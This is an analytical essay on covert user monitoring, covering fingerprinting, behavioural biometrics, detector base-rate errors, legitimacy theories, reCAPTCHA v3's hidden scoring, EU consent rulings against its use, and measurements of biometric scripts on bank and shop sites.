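# Covert monitoring of users as a safety measure, and what it costs in legitimacy

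## What covert monitoring is and how its costs are judged

Websites, banks and AI companies monitor their users to stop bots, fraud and dangerous misuse, and they often keep part of that monitoring secret. Low Entropy, a security specialist's blog, describes one such design, which Google once proposed. One site judges how trustworthy a visitor is and gives her browser a token, a small piece of data that she must hand over to get into other sites. Every visitor gets a token, but a suspicious visitor's token carries a secret mark. She may be a thief, or she may just own an unusual computer, and in either case she never learns about the mark. Google's token was only a proposal, but sites already hide their suspicions in simpler ways, for example by letting a suspected fraudster carry on with no visible reaction.

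Covert monitoring means collecting or analysing data about users without telling them that it happens, what rule governs it, or when it has affected them. Monitoring can be partly covert. For example, a bank may publish a general notice of the monitoring and its purpose but not tell a customer that its software has just flagged him as a probable thief. Some covert monitoring protects the people being monitored. Low Entropy describes browser tracking as bad for privacy but says people should be happy that their bank does it.

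### What a monitor can hide

A company can hide four separate things about its monitoring: that it exists, the rule it applies, the fact that it has acted on a particular user, and the technical signals its detector relies on. Suppose a bank monitors how customers type. It reveals the monitoring by telling customers about it, and the rule by adding that it will hold a large transfer when the typing looks like someone else's. It reveals an action by writing to a customer that it has held her transfer, and why. The signals are details such as which pauses the software measures and how big a difference triggers it.

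Most disputes about covert monitoring concern whether users know that it exists, what rule it enforces and what actions it takes. The French decisions on reCAPTCHA, Google's bot test, depended on what sites had told visitors and whether they had asked for consent. But the security argument for secrecy mostly supports hiding the signals a detector uses. Fraud detection looks for patterns found in past attacks, so an attacker who learns a pattern can avoid it. Low Entropy calls this "brittle" compared with other security work. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an encryption system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, and fraud detectors have no equivalent of the key. Some signals still work when disclosed, though, because a thief who reads that a bank monitors typing still does not know how the customer types.

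Sites also have a security reason to hide their actions, at least for a while. An attacker who is refused instantly can change one thing at a time and retry until something works, so sites delay their response or report only totals. With click fraud, where a website fakes visits to the adverts it carries, the delay does little harm because the advertiser pays later and can refuse then. This reasoning justifies a delay much better than it justifies permanent silence. A company cannot notify only the innocent users it flags, because it doesn't know which ones they are.

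### How a fingerprint and a behavioural signal are built

Fingerprinting identifies or classifies a device by combining its observable properties, without storing anything on it. A cookie, the older tool, is a small file that a site saves in the browser and that the user can delete. Georgetown Law's *Digital Fingerprinting* (2026), a technical briefing, lists the properties usually collected. A script on the page reads the screen's resolution and colour depth, the time zone and the language. It checks which fonts the device has, a distinctive set because it depends on the operating system and the software the owner has installed. It looks up the model and driver version of the graphics chip. Then it draws text and shapes on an invisible canvas and reads back the pixels. Different chips, drivers and fonts render the same drawing slightly differently, and the script condenses the result into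 a short code.

The site's server also sees the visitor's IP address, the number that tells it where to send the page. The address has historically been one of the strongest clues for recognising a visitor, though services that mask it are now making it less useful. Some fingerprinting needs no script. *SoK* (Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 255 papers on web tracking, separates active fingerprinting from passive fingerprinting, in which an observer classifies a device from the way its traffic uses network protocols.

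Few of these properties identify a user alone, but a combination of them can. Suppose one visitor in 20 has the same screen settings as a given user, one in 50 the same time zone and language, and one in 1,000 the same rendering of the test drawing. One visitor in a million would match on all three if they were independent, but they overlap (everyone with a certain phone has the same screen and the same chip), so the real share is higher. Still, Georgetown Law cites a project by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which found that 83.6% of browsers had a unique fingerprint, though people who visit a site to test their own privacy may not be typical. Users cannot clear a fingerprint, because the device holds nothing to delete and the same hardware gives the same code on the next visit.

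Advertisers want a fingerprint that singles out one person, but fraud teams often want one that many fake visitors share. An attacker who runs thousands of visits from the same software may disguise its obvious properties and forget others, and the site can then give extra scrutiny to every browser with those remaining properties. Some of those browsers will belong to legitimate users who happen to have the same setup.

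Behavioural signals come from what the user does. A browser reports each key press, key release and pointer position to the page's scripts, along with its time. A script can then compute how long each key is held, the gap before the next key, and the speed and curve of the pointer's path. A crude bot types with identical gaps between keys, or its pointer jumps straight to a button. A better bot adds random variation, but according to Low Entropy, an attacker running one script at scale is unlikely to reproduce the diversity of a real crowd. A bank can also compare a customer's typing today with their typing last month. Both uses are called behavioural biometrics, and both can fail for someone who has a tremor, pastes passwords or never touches a mouse.

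### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Software usually turns such measurements into a score, and the company picks a cut-off above which it acts. Any cut-off will miss some abusers and flag some legitimate users (false positives). The share of flags that are correct depends on the detector and, very heavily, on how common abuse is.

Suppose a detector screens one million sessions, catching 95% of the abusive ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. If 2% of the sessions are abusive, it catches 19,000 of the 20,000 abusive sessions and wrongly flags 9,800 of the other 980,000. If only 0.1% are abusive, it catches 950 of the 1,000 abusive sessions and wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000, so about 9% of its flags are correct.

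| Share of sessions that are abusive | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

The top row matters because a vendor may well test its detector on a sample that is half abusers. It can then truthfully report that 99% of flags are correct, even though ten out of eleven will be wrong on a site where abuse is rare. In general, if p is the share of abusive sessions, the share of correct flags is 0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.01(1 − p)). Abuse must make up slightly more than 1% of sessions before half of this detector's flags are correct. Between the bottom two rows, the number of people it wrongly flags hardly changes, while the number of abusers it stops falls by a factor of twenty.

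Such a detector can still be useful. Its 9,990 mistakes are an annoyance if a flag leads to an extra puzzle or a text message, but a scandal if it leads to a closed account or a call to the police. A second check with the same error rates, making its mistakes independently of the first, would cut the 9,990 wrong flags to about 100 and keep about 900 of the 950 right ones. Independence is hard to get, though, because a person whose browser looks odd to one detector will probably look odd to the next. Asking the user is a far more independent check, but a company that hides its flags can't do that. It also loses the complaints that would have helped it learn how often it is wrong.

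### Tests of legitimacy

Whether a company may make such mistakes in secret is a question of legitimacy, which here means the acceptance a monitor deserves because the people it watches could know its rules, find them fair and contest its mistakes. Users' actual acceptance is not a good test, because users who don't know about monitoring won't object to it. Much of the theory is about governments and needs some care when applied to companies, because users don't elect a company's fraud team and can leave a website more easily than a country, though leaving a bank or software chosen by an employer may be harder.

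**Kant's publicity principle.** In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. He reasoned that if I have to hide my principle for it to succeed, everyone would oppose it, because it threatens them with injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that a principle that fails this test is unjust, but one that passes may be unjust for other reasons. Kant saw that a ruler with irresistible power can announce almost any plan without spoiling it. A company whose users have nowhere else to go can do the same.

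The main objection is that Kant never fixed how detailed the principle should be. If police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, the raid would fail, yet keeping the date secret does not make it unjust. The general rule that police may make surprise raids passes the test, but the specific plan to raid on Tuesday fails it. The encyclopedia takes up a repair from the philosopher David Luban, which seems worth adopting. In his version, if publicity would defeat a plan, that is a sign of injustice only if the people who would defeat it have morally good grounds for doing so. Bot operators who would rewrite their scripts on seeing a list of signals have no such grounds, but customers who would leave a bank on learning that it sells their typing data do.

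The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) for second-order publicity, the idea that a secret can be justified if the decision to keep that kind of secret is itself public. Pozen's law review article on state secrets, *Deep Secrecy* (2010), gives the example of the American classification system, in which the documents are secret but the president publishes the rules for classifying them. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska builds on Thompson in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018). She argues that citizens authorise a government to make decisions within limits they have set, so they need to know the limits and have a way to hold officials to account, but they need not know each decision. By this argument, a user who accepts a website's published rule against bots has also accepted its enforcement by signals she does not know.

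Pozen objects that a public rule prepares people for some secrets much better than for others. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government had secret military plans, but the general rule gave them no real notice that it was running radiation experiments on human subjects. A privacy policy that mentions "device information" collected for "security" has the same weakness.

Thompson also accepted secrecy where it is necessary, and that argument is easier to abuse. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Mokrosinska argues that necessity alone cannot make secrecy legitimate. If officials may override accountability once a threat is serious enough, each new threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold, until it no longer limits anything. Her example is the British government's veto on releasing Cabinet minutes, which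 the law reserved for exceptional circumstances. The Information Commissioner complained that disclosing Cabinet minutes would, by definition, always count as exceptional. A fraud team that decides alone what it must hide is in a similar position.

**Pozen's deep and shallow secrets.** A secret is shallow when people know that someone is withholding information from them, and deep when they do not know even that. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele devised the distinction for disputes between private parties, so it fits companies and customers fairly well. Someone who faces a shallow secret can ask questions, complain or walk away, while someone who faces a deep one has no reason to. For Pozen, depth is a matter of degree and depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. A detector that only the fraud team knows about is therefore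 a deeper secret than one that the company's lawyers and a regulator have also examined, even if users know about neither. He thinks deep secrets are much harder to defend because outsiders can neither correct the decision nor contribute to it.

Pozen himself points out that whether a secret is deep depends on how one describes it, which he calls the problem of specification. A detector is not a deep secret if it is described as website security, which everyone knows exists in some form, but it is a deep secret to nearly everybody if it is described as "this site inspects my graphics chip". Pozen has no general answer, and suggests looking at what people had notice of and could reasonably expect.

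The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people accept authority in practice. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts, and interviewed some of them again a year later. Whether they saw the authorities as legitimate depended more on whether they thought the process had been fair than on whether they got what they wanted. Tyler's idea of a fair process includes a chance to explain your side to a neutral decision-maker who treats you with respect. A system that flags users without telling them gives them no such chance.

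The objection to Tyler's work is that it measures feelings of fairness. A company can produce those feelings with a courteous appeal form that never changes a decision, and people who do not know about a monitor do not feel unfairly treated by it. His work helps predict whether users will accept monitoring, which experiments on trust can check, but it cannot establish whether they should. Pozen predicts that a deep secret does no direct damage to trust while it lasts but can cause more outrage than a shallow one when it comes out.

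In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that privacy depends less on secrecy than on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting it came from. Her theory describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the conditions on passing it along. To judge a new technology, one compares it with a similar, familiar setting (a search engine is a bit like a public library) and asks whether the new flow breaks that setting's norms. A flow that does is suspect, but it may still be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the setting or wider moral and political values.

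It may be fine for a customer's typing data to go to a bank's fraud team for use against thieves, but sending the same data on to an advertiser is a different flow, with a new recipient and new conditions. Fingerprinting is used for both fraud prevention and advertising. In 2019 Google said that it "subverts user choice and is wrong", but in February 2025, as Georgetown Law recounts, the company began to allow the technique in its advertising products. Better disclosure would not necessarily help. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) Nissenbaum argued that notice and consent fail because they assume people can understand everything relevant to their choice at the moment they click. She wanted limits on what sites may collect in each context, whatever the user has agreed to.

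Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, objects that the theory leaves a lot to judgement: which familiar setting to compare with, what its norms are, and whether a breach serves its purposes. He argues that in court this latitude will favour the company, which has more money and more practice. For example, a company can nearly always say that a flow of data helps prevent fraud. Nissenbaum (2019) herself identified another gap in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. Bare GPS coordinates appear to have no meaning, so the theory's norms do not apply to them. Keystroke timings look equally meaningless until software turns them into a judgement about the person typing.

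## Invisible bot scoring: Google's reCAPTCHA v3

reCAPTCHA is a Google service that other companies put on their websites to tell people from bots. The first version made every visitor read distorted text and type it into a box. The second also used signals that visitors did not see, and about half of them got through with a single click. In October 2018 Google launched a third version with no puzzle at all. Liu (2018), in *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3*, promised "a frictionless experience": the software analyses visitors in the background and gives the site a score for how suspicious each interaction looks. With a puzzle, visitors at least knew that the site was checking them, and they could prove it wrong by solving it. The third version took away both.

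### How the score works

A site that uses v3 adds Google's script to its pages. When a visitor does something the site wants to check, such as logging in, the script produces a token and the page passes it to the site's server. The server sends the token to Google and gets back a score from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely a legitimate visitor). Google suggests 0.5 as a first threshold in its developer guide, *reCAPTCHA v3*. It also recommends running the script in the background of other pages, not just on forms, because the system works best with plenty of data on both normal and abusive behaviour.

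Google sends the score only to the site, and many sites receive little else. According to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*, the scale has 11 levels, and a site with a billing account can also get reason codes, for example that the behaviour matched an automated agent or that unusually heavy traffic came from the same source. A site without a billing account gets only four of the levels (0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9), so thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same effect. It also gets no reasons, so the owner of a small online shop may be unable to tell a customer why she can't log in.

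Each site decides how to use the score. Liu suggested that sites could combine it with their own records, feed it into their own fraud models, or ask low scorers for further proof, such as a code sent to their phone. Google advises sites to act "behind the scenes" instead of blocking traffic. Its examples include an extra email check at login, limits on friend requests, sending risky comments to moderation, and putting "real sales ahead of bots". A visitor who has to enter an emailed code knows that something has happened, but one whose comment sits in a moderation queue, or whose order waits behind other people's, may never find out. Sites can report Google's mistakes to Google, but these visitors can't.

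Visitors do get a small general notice, normally a reCAPTCHA badge in the corner of the page. Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* lets sites hide the badge if they say somewhere that reCAPTCHA protects the site. Mobile apps don't need the badge or the statement. Neither notice includes the visitor's score or the rule the site applies.

### The Google cookie

The score seemed to depend partly on whether the browser had a connected Google account. In *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning*, Akrout, Feriani and Akrout (2019) ran simulated visits and found that a browser with a connected account scored higher than one without, but they gave no figures for the difference. Most of their simulated visits without an account still scored 0.9, so an account was not essential for a high score.

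The magazine *Fast Company* covered this in June 2019. In an extract on the technology site Slashdot, *Google's New ReCAPTCHA Has a Dark Side*, two researchers say that Google appears to check whether the browser holds the cookie that keeps people logged in to their Google accounts. Knibbs' *Google's reCAPTCHA v3 System Prompts Privacy Criticism* names them as Mohamed Akrout and Marcos Perona. The *Fast Company* article also raised the larger concern that if sites put v3 on every page, as Google recommended, Google could in principle see every one of those pages that a logged-in user visits. Nobody showed that Google was building such a record, but it would be technically possible because the script usually loads from google.com. Google warns in its documentation that this domain "may have other cookies set" and offers a different domain to sites that want to avoid them.

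Checking the cookie makes sense for security because an account with years of ordinary use is hard to fake in bulk, so its presence is decent evidence that the user is a person. But the same test makes Google's customers look more human than everyone else, even on sites that have nothing to do with Google.

Google publicly described what it does with the data but did not explain how the cookie affects the score. It said its policy was to use the information to improve reCAPTCHA and for "general security purposes", and not for personalised advertising. When The Register (2020) asked whether another part of the advertising business might use the data, such as to fight ad fraud, a spokesperson repeated the policy. Google Cloud has made the same promise about the paid version, and its terms also forbid customers from using the service to judge someone's creditworthiness, job application or insurability.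 These commitments do limit how the data can be used, but "general security" could easily include catching fake clicks on adverts that Google sells, and Google did not rule that out.

### Who scores badly

The clearest evidence is about Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address by relaying traffic through volunteers' computers. Akrout and colleagues got a score of 0.3 when they used it, below Google's suggested threshold, and guessed that reCAPTCHA was checking addresses against a list of Tor's. But an opinion piece in Digital Commerce 360 included data from PerimeterX, a rival seller of bot detection, which attributed at least 52.3% of Tor traffic to humans. PerimeterX had an interest in making Google look crude, and it counted any traffic that did not behave automatically as human, which would include a good enough bot. Still, if the figure is roughly right, a site that treated all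 Tor visitors as bots would be wrong about half the time. As the base-rate calculation showed, it would be wrong far more often if it did the same to a group in which bots were rare.

The best evidence on VPNs, which route traffic through a shared server, comes from Google's documentation. Google lists reasons why reCAPTCHA may refuse a request outright, including a shared corporate VPN, public Wi-Fi, or an IP address that an internet provider reassigned to a new customer after someone else misused it. These conditions also seem likely to lower the v3 score, though Google does not say so.

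Akrout and colleagues also tested a real person using a browser controlled by Selenium, a common automation tool. The person got a low score every time. In that test, the score depended on the software, regardless of who was moving the mouse.

The evidence on privacy tools and uncommon browsers is weaker. The 2019 finding implies some penalty for privacy tools, because anyone who blocks or deletes cookies loses the advantage of a Google account. But an unusual browser does not always count against its user. An older test of commercial bot detectors (not v3 in particular) found that protected sites mostly stopped basic bots, but bots in browsers that bots seldom use, such as Safari and mobile Chrome, got through on up to 82% of those sites. Better evidence is hard to collect because visitors never see their scores and so cannot compare them.

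### How common bot detectors are

*Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) has the best recent figures on bot detection in general. The researchers visited the top 10,000 sites in a standard popularity ranking with four automated browser setups: Firefox and Chromium (the open-source browser behind Chrome), each with a visible window and without one ("headless"). They inserted code before each page's scripts ran to log which browser properties the scripts read.

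They also set traps using traces that automation tools leave in a browser and ordinary browsers lack, such as a property with the tool's name in it. A script that checks for one of these is almost certainly looking for bots. Of the 7,944 sites that returned usable data, 46% checked for at least one property with no plausible use except detecting automation. The most popular, which 34% of sites read, is a flag that browsers set when software is controlling them. Nearly a third still checked for PhantomJS, a discontinued automation tool, so detection scripts seem to gain new checks and rarely lose old ones.

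Gundelach and colleagues found reCAPTCHA's script on 398 sites, about 5% of those with usable data. In 2019, Knibbs reported that v3 alone was on 25% of the top 10,000 sites. The two counts may use different methods, but part of the gap is probably because Gundelach's team visited only homepages, while sites tend to put bot checks on login and payment pages. For *Beyond the Crawl* (2025), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic paid 30 people to browse 3,000 popular sites. Automated visits missed 45% of the fingerprinting sites that these people came across, partly because the software could not log in. The 46% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

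A site can look for bots without turning them away. About 15% of sites refused headless Chromium, and about 7% refused each of the other three browsers. Of the 1,554 sites that refused at least one browser, the researchers attributed the refusal to bot detection in 82% of cases and to causes such as country restrictions or server faults in the rest. By default, headless Chromium identifies itself as headless in every request. To test whether this explained its higher refusal rate, the researchers changed this identifier and revisited the sites that had refused only this browser. Of the 784 that responded, 75% let it in. So most of the extra refusals depended on information the browser sent openly, which sites could act on without secretly observing anything.

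The study counted only explicit refusals, so it could not detect the quieter measures that Google recommends, such as a slower queue or a hidden comment. It also had no human visitors for comparison, so it could not measure how often sites mistake people for bots. All its browsers ran from one German data centre, which probably made them look more suspicious than browsers on a home connection.

### Does a bot check need consent?

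In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive allows a site to store information on a visitor's device, or access information already there, only if the visitor has received clear information and consented. It exempts access that serves only to transmit a communication, and access that is strictly necessary for an online service the user has expressly requested. The dispute over reCAPTCHA is about whether a script that reads information from the device is accessing it in the legal sense and, if so, whether security makes that access strictly necessary.

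The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed access in guidelines published in November 2023 and revised slightly in October 2024. Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice* (2023), a law firm's summary, stresses that the rule covers more than cookies. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) argues that the board stretched the words "storage", "information" and "access" very wide, perhaps with unintended consequences. The objection has some force, because the way a graphics chip draws a test image was never stored; the script creates that information on the spot. But a narrow reading would also be odd, since a site would need consent for a cookie but not for a fingerprint, which is harder to avoid.

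There are two plausible positions on whether scoring users at login is strictly necessary. One is that it isn't, because a person who logs in hasn't asked for a score. Site operators can reply that nobody wants a login that bots can break into. The French data protection authority, CNIL, partly accepts that reply. In its decision on the payment company NS Cards France, CNIL (2023) cited its own 2021 ruling against the newspaper publisher Figaro and said that a site needs no consent to read a user's device if the sole purpose is to secure a login for the benefit of its users.

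reCAPTCHA did not meet that test. In March 2023 CNIL fined the scooter-rental company Cityscoot €125,000, mainly for recording the position of its rented scooters every 30 seconds. CNIL's *Geolocation of rental scooters* (2023) also lists the use of reCAPTCHA at sign-up, login and password recovery, without notice or consent. The NS Cards decision followed in December 2023, with a total fine of €105,000. Most of that was for other failings, such as weak passwords. Only €15,000 was for access to devices, and that sum covered Google Analytics cookies as well as reCAPTCHA, which CNIL's *Electronic payment* says potentially affected 700,000 account holders.

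NS Cards did not deny the facts but argued that Google's information about the service was so opaque that punishing Google's customers was unfair. CNIL replied that NS Cards was responsible for the tool because it had chosen it. CNIL concluded from Google's own terms that securing the login was not the only purpose of the data collection, so it did not need to find out what Google did with the data. Under those terms, reCAPTCHA sends hardware and software information to Google for analysis, and sites must get users' permission.

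The company first made reCAPTCHA conditional on consent, then replaced it. A bot check that visitors can decline is not much use unless the site has another check for those who refuse, because bots will decline it. In practice the decision pushes sites towards tools that need no consent.

The ruling rested on Google's terms, so new terms might lead to a different result. In January, Sheik (2026) announced in *Switching Google’s role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* that Google, which had considered itself a controller, would become a processor on 2 April. In EU data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. Under the new terms, the site is the only controller, and Google promises to use the data only to provide reCAPTCHA and keep its security effective.

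heise online's *No more data collection frenzy* (2026), a German news report, saw a shift of power towards website operators. The law firm Scheja & Partners' *reCAPTCHA* (2026) called the change "only a clarification" and doubted that it settled compliance. Customers replying to Sheik's announcement were divided too. One asked how a site could instruct Google at all, given that Google writes the contract and the site can only accept it. A European data protection officer thought the new model better than the old one, and pointed out that Google could not run a free, standardised service while following different orders from every customer.

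Both of them have a point. Sheik said that reCAPTCHA would otherwise work exactly as before, so Google presumably still receives the same information. It may use that information to keep its detection effective against new threats, which helps Google's other customers as well as the site that collected it. It is unclear whether CNIL would regard that use as part of securing one site's login.

The change leaves visitors dependent on each site to explain how their data is used. The reCAPTCHA badge no longer links to Google's privacy policy, and Google has asked sites to remove their own links to it. Google recommends that sites check their privacy notices for this explanation, but those notices can be inadequate. CNIL found, for example, that NS Cards' privacy policy was incomplete and out of date, and that it was in English although most of the customers spoke French.

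Lawmakers have moved towards a clearer security exception. The UK kept the EU's device rule after Brexit, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists purposes that count as strictly necessary, including preventing or detecting fraud in connection with the service the user has requested. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would allow access to a device without consent to maintain or restore the security of a service the user has asked for. Under either text, sites would still have to explain their use of personal data, as general data protection law requires. The dispute would then be over what counts as security or fraud. A bank login fits easily, but a news site that fingerprints every reader to keep AI scrapers out is a harder case, since a scraper may not be defrauding anyone.

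### The same data for security and advertising

Supporters of a security exception say that fingerprinting a device to stop bots is different from fingerprinting it to sell adverts. A site checking for bots only has to answer one question about one visit and can then delete the data, while an advertiser needs to keep it. They also argue that asking for consent makes sense for advertising but not for security, because the people most eager to refuse are the ones the site is trying to stop.

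Critics reply that the scripts collect the same things, and Annamalai and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell from a script's behaviour what it is for. Gundelach and colleagues found that, on sites that refused even browsers with a visible window, scripts from Cloudflare, a large web security provider, checked for 13 traces of automation on average. These scripts also used all eight kinds of fingerprinting that the study tracked, including canvas drawing, fonts and graphics. Trackers can also use fingerprints to undo a user's privacy choices. Vekaria and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found trackers using fingerprints to restore cookies that users had deleted on at least 1,150 of the 30,000 most popular sites.

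Critics are right that nobody can verify the purpose of the signals by inspecting the script, but some signals are easier to justify than others. A property that only automation tools leave behind reveals almost nothing about the person using the browser, so an advertiser would have little use for it. A canvas fingerprint is useful for both security and advertising, so an exception for it should depend on limits that a regulator can check, such as how long a company keeps the fingerprint and who else receives it. A Google login cookie identifies a person's account, and it is the hardest of the three to defend as a security signal on somebody else's website.

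The least intrusive signals are also the easiest to fake. Gundelach and colleagues got past 75% of the sites they retested by changing what their browser declared about itself, and any bot operator can do the same. They expect simple checks to lose their value, and nearly half of the sites in their study already probe for more than what the browser declares.

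## Behavioural biometrics at bank logins and checkouts

Banks and shops use behavioural biometrics to detect bots and thieves from how they type or move a mouse. Making a bot move a mouse like a person takes more work than changing the details its browser sends, and a thief with a stolen password will struggle to type it as its owner does. The Royal Bank of Scotland began testing the technique around 2016 and, according to Bonnington in the Daily Dot, tracked more than 2,000 movements, such as how many fingers a customer used and the angle of the phone.

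### Recognising a customer and classifying a stranger

The Australian bank ANZ tells customers on its *Online security* web page that it looks for behaviour "inconsistent with your usual patterns or that of a human user". To check a customer's usual patterns, ANZ needs a stored profile of how she types and swipes. Checking whether a visitor is human requires only a model of how people in general differ from programs, so it works without knowing who the visitor is. A shop with a first-time customer can run only the human test, unless its security vendor already has a profile of her from elsewhere.

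That is possible because vendors often hold the data themselves, according to a 2018 New York Times report in the NZ Herald. In a passage of the report that Rolfe reposted in *Are you being tracked*, some companies only weeded out automated attacks and suspicious transactions, while others had collected tens of millions of profiles that could identify customers by touch.

A stored profile carries much more privacy risk than a one-off check. A customer can change a leaked password but not the way she types, and a profile could recognise her where she has not given her name. Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *KVC-onGoing*, suggest using typing to link accounts that belong to one person, such as someone who harasses others on social networks. They also cite studies that tried to predict gender, age, emotions and mother tongue from typing. A one-off check for bots needs no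 stored profile, and the company could delete the data as soon as it had an answer. But both can use the same script, so a customer can't tell which one her bank is running.

### From key press to decision

A bank's login page may load a script, often a vendor's, that times a customer's typing and pointer movements. If she types an eight-character password, the script records 16 key events and sends their times to a server, which turns them into measurements of her typing. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, derived 42 measurements from a password of that length.

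The server then compares the measurements with a profile from earlier logins. The simplest method divides each measurement's distance from the customer's average by how much she normally varies, and adds up the results. If she usually holds the first key for 100 milliseconds, give or take 10, holding it for 130 today adds 3 to the total. For a customer who normally varies by 30, the same difference adds 1. A higher total means the typing looks less like the customer's. Newer methods use a neural network trained on many typists to place samples from the same person close together.

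The bank can combine this score with other evidence. ASB, a New Zealand bank, says on its customer page *Behavioural Security* that it also collects the device's model, settings and IP address and, with permission, its location. If the activity doesn't match the customer's normal behaviour, the fraud team contacts her to check that it is really her. Another bank might ask for a code or hold the payment. Some systems also test how the user reacts, and Rolfe's repost describes sites that deliberately make the mouse pointer vanish to do this.

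ASB promises that its system can't see what customers type. That is technically feasible, since Parkinson and colleagues' methods used only timings. But the browser gives a script both the key pressed and the time, so customers have to trust the bank and its vendor to ignore which keys they press.

### How many sites use it

Bara, Tariq and Hengartner counted these scripts on the web in *Finding Behavioural Biometrics Scripts on the Web Using Dynamic Taint Analysis*, presented in February 2026 at MADWeb, a workshop of the NDSS security symposium. Vendors scramble their code to make it hard to analyse, so the researchers used taint analysis, which labels data at its source and tracks the label through each calculation until the data leaves the program. Their modified version of Firefox labelled mouse and keyboard events and recorded which scripts sent them, or something computed from them,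 over the network. On scripts from 15 known vendors, their improved software could follow the data in 14 cases, compared with 3 for the original.

Many scripts send this data for other reasons, such as session replay, which lets a site watch a reconstruction of a visit, or heatmaps, which show where visitors click. To separate these from biometrics, the researchers classified 126 scripts by hand, using clues such as vendor names, keywords and the addresses that received the data. They labelled 56 as behavioural biometrics and 70 as something else, then trained five classifiers on features such as how many events a script collected and how many operations it performed on them. The best classifier got 24 of the 25 test scripts right, but the researchers saw signs that the classifiers had learned quirks of their small sample, so they used the classifiers only to flag scripts for manual inspection.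 They inspected any script that at least one classifier flagged.

In March and April 2025 the researchers sent a program to the main pages of 20,000 popular sites, where it clicked, typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. It got usable results from 13,278 sites and found 2,913 scripts that sent out mouse or keyboard data. The classifiers flagged 652 of these scripts. The researchers confirmed 50 as behavioural biometrics and could not decide about 36 others. They repeated the test on bank websites and online shops, including shops that run on Shopify, a large e-commerce platform.

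| Pages visited | Sites with usable results | Sites with a confirmed script | Sites with only a possible script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular sites, main page | 13,278 | 41 (0.31%) | 25 (0.19%) |
| US banks, main page | 462 | 3 (0.65%) | 0 |
| US banks, login page | 462 | 21 (4.55%) | 0 |
| 500 popular sites, login page | 500 | 5 (1.00%) | 10 (2.00%) |
| Shopify shops, checkout | 507 | 0 | 188 (37.08%) |
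| Other shops, checkout | 41 | 0 | 4 (9.76%) |

The researchers' estimate of 0.31% to 0.50% for popular sites comes from the top row. The higher figure includes the possible cases, 14 of which were Amazon sites. Banks were seven times as likely to have a confirmed script on the login page as on the main page.

The evidence on checkouts is weaker. Bara and colleagues report higher use there too, but they confirmed no checkout scripts. Nearly all the possible cases involve the same script on Shopify's checkout page. The researchers strongly suspect it is biometric because it loads only at checkout, belongs to no known analytics company and handles data much like the confirmed scripts. They found no documentation of it on Shopify's website.

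The overall figures are probably too low. The headline estimate for the popular sites covers only main pages, and the study did not cover mobile apps. Scripts from known vendors were also easier to confirm, so the study could have missed a bank's in-house system. Mastercard Canada helped fund the research, and Mastercard owns NuData, one of the 15 vendors, though it is hard to see how that would have skewed the count.

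*Tracking for Good* (Tariq, 2025), a master's thesis from the same group, gives much higher numbers. It examined 9,502 US banking sites and found behavioural scripts on 15.8% of those where the crawler could find a login page, against 1.79% of general sites. Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Tariq analysed code without running it, which can count inactive scripts, and left out banks without a discoverable login page, while the later study counted every bank site it could load. The true share of US banks with these scripts is probably between 4.55% and 15.8%.

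On the popular sites, at most 3% of the scripts that sent out mouse or keyboard data were for behavioural biometrics. Most of the others were for analytics, heatmaps or session replay. A site that records its visitors' mouse movements is therefore unlikely to be doing it for security.

### How often the systems are wrong

The independent error rates come from academic systems, not from the products that banks buy. Stragapede and colleagues ran an open contest using recordings of more than 185,000 people who had copied sentences in an online typing test. Each system received five sentences typed by each test typist and had to judge whether other sentences came from the same person. The best system had an equal error rate of 3.33% on computers and 3.61% on phones, measured at the cut-off where it wrongly rejected genuine users as often as it wrongly accepted impostors.

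A bank can choose a stricter or looser cut-off. Suppose it has a million logins a day, 100 of them by thieves, and its system performs as well as the best system in the contest did on computers.

| Share of thieves let through | Thieves caught | Customers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 441,700 |
| 1% | 99 | 119,600 |
| 3.33% | 97 | 33,300 |
| 10% | 90 | 5,100 |

Even the loosest of these cut-offs flags more than 50 customers for every thief, so no bank could lock accounts on a flag alone. Setting a separate cut-off for each person reduced the error rate on computers to 0.77%, but the organisers picked each cut-off using the same scores they then graded, so a real bank should expect a higher error rate.

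The contest also left out much of what makes the problem hard. Each person typed everything in one sitting on one device. The impostors were other people typing normally, without trying to imitate a victim. Each sample was a full sentence, while a user logging in may type only a password.

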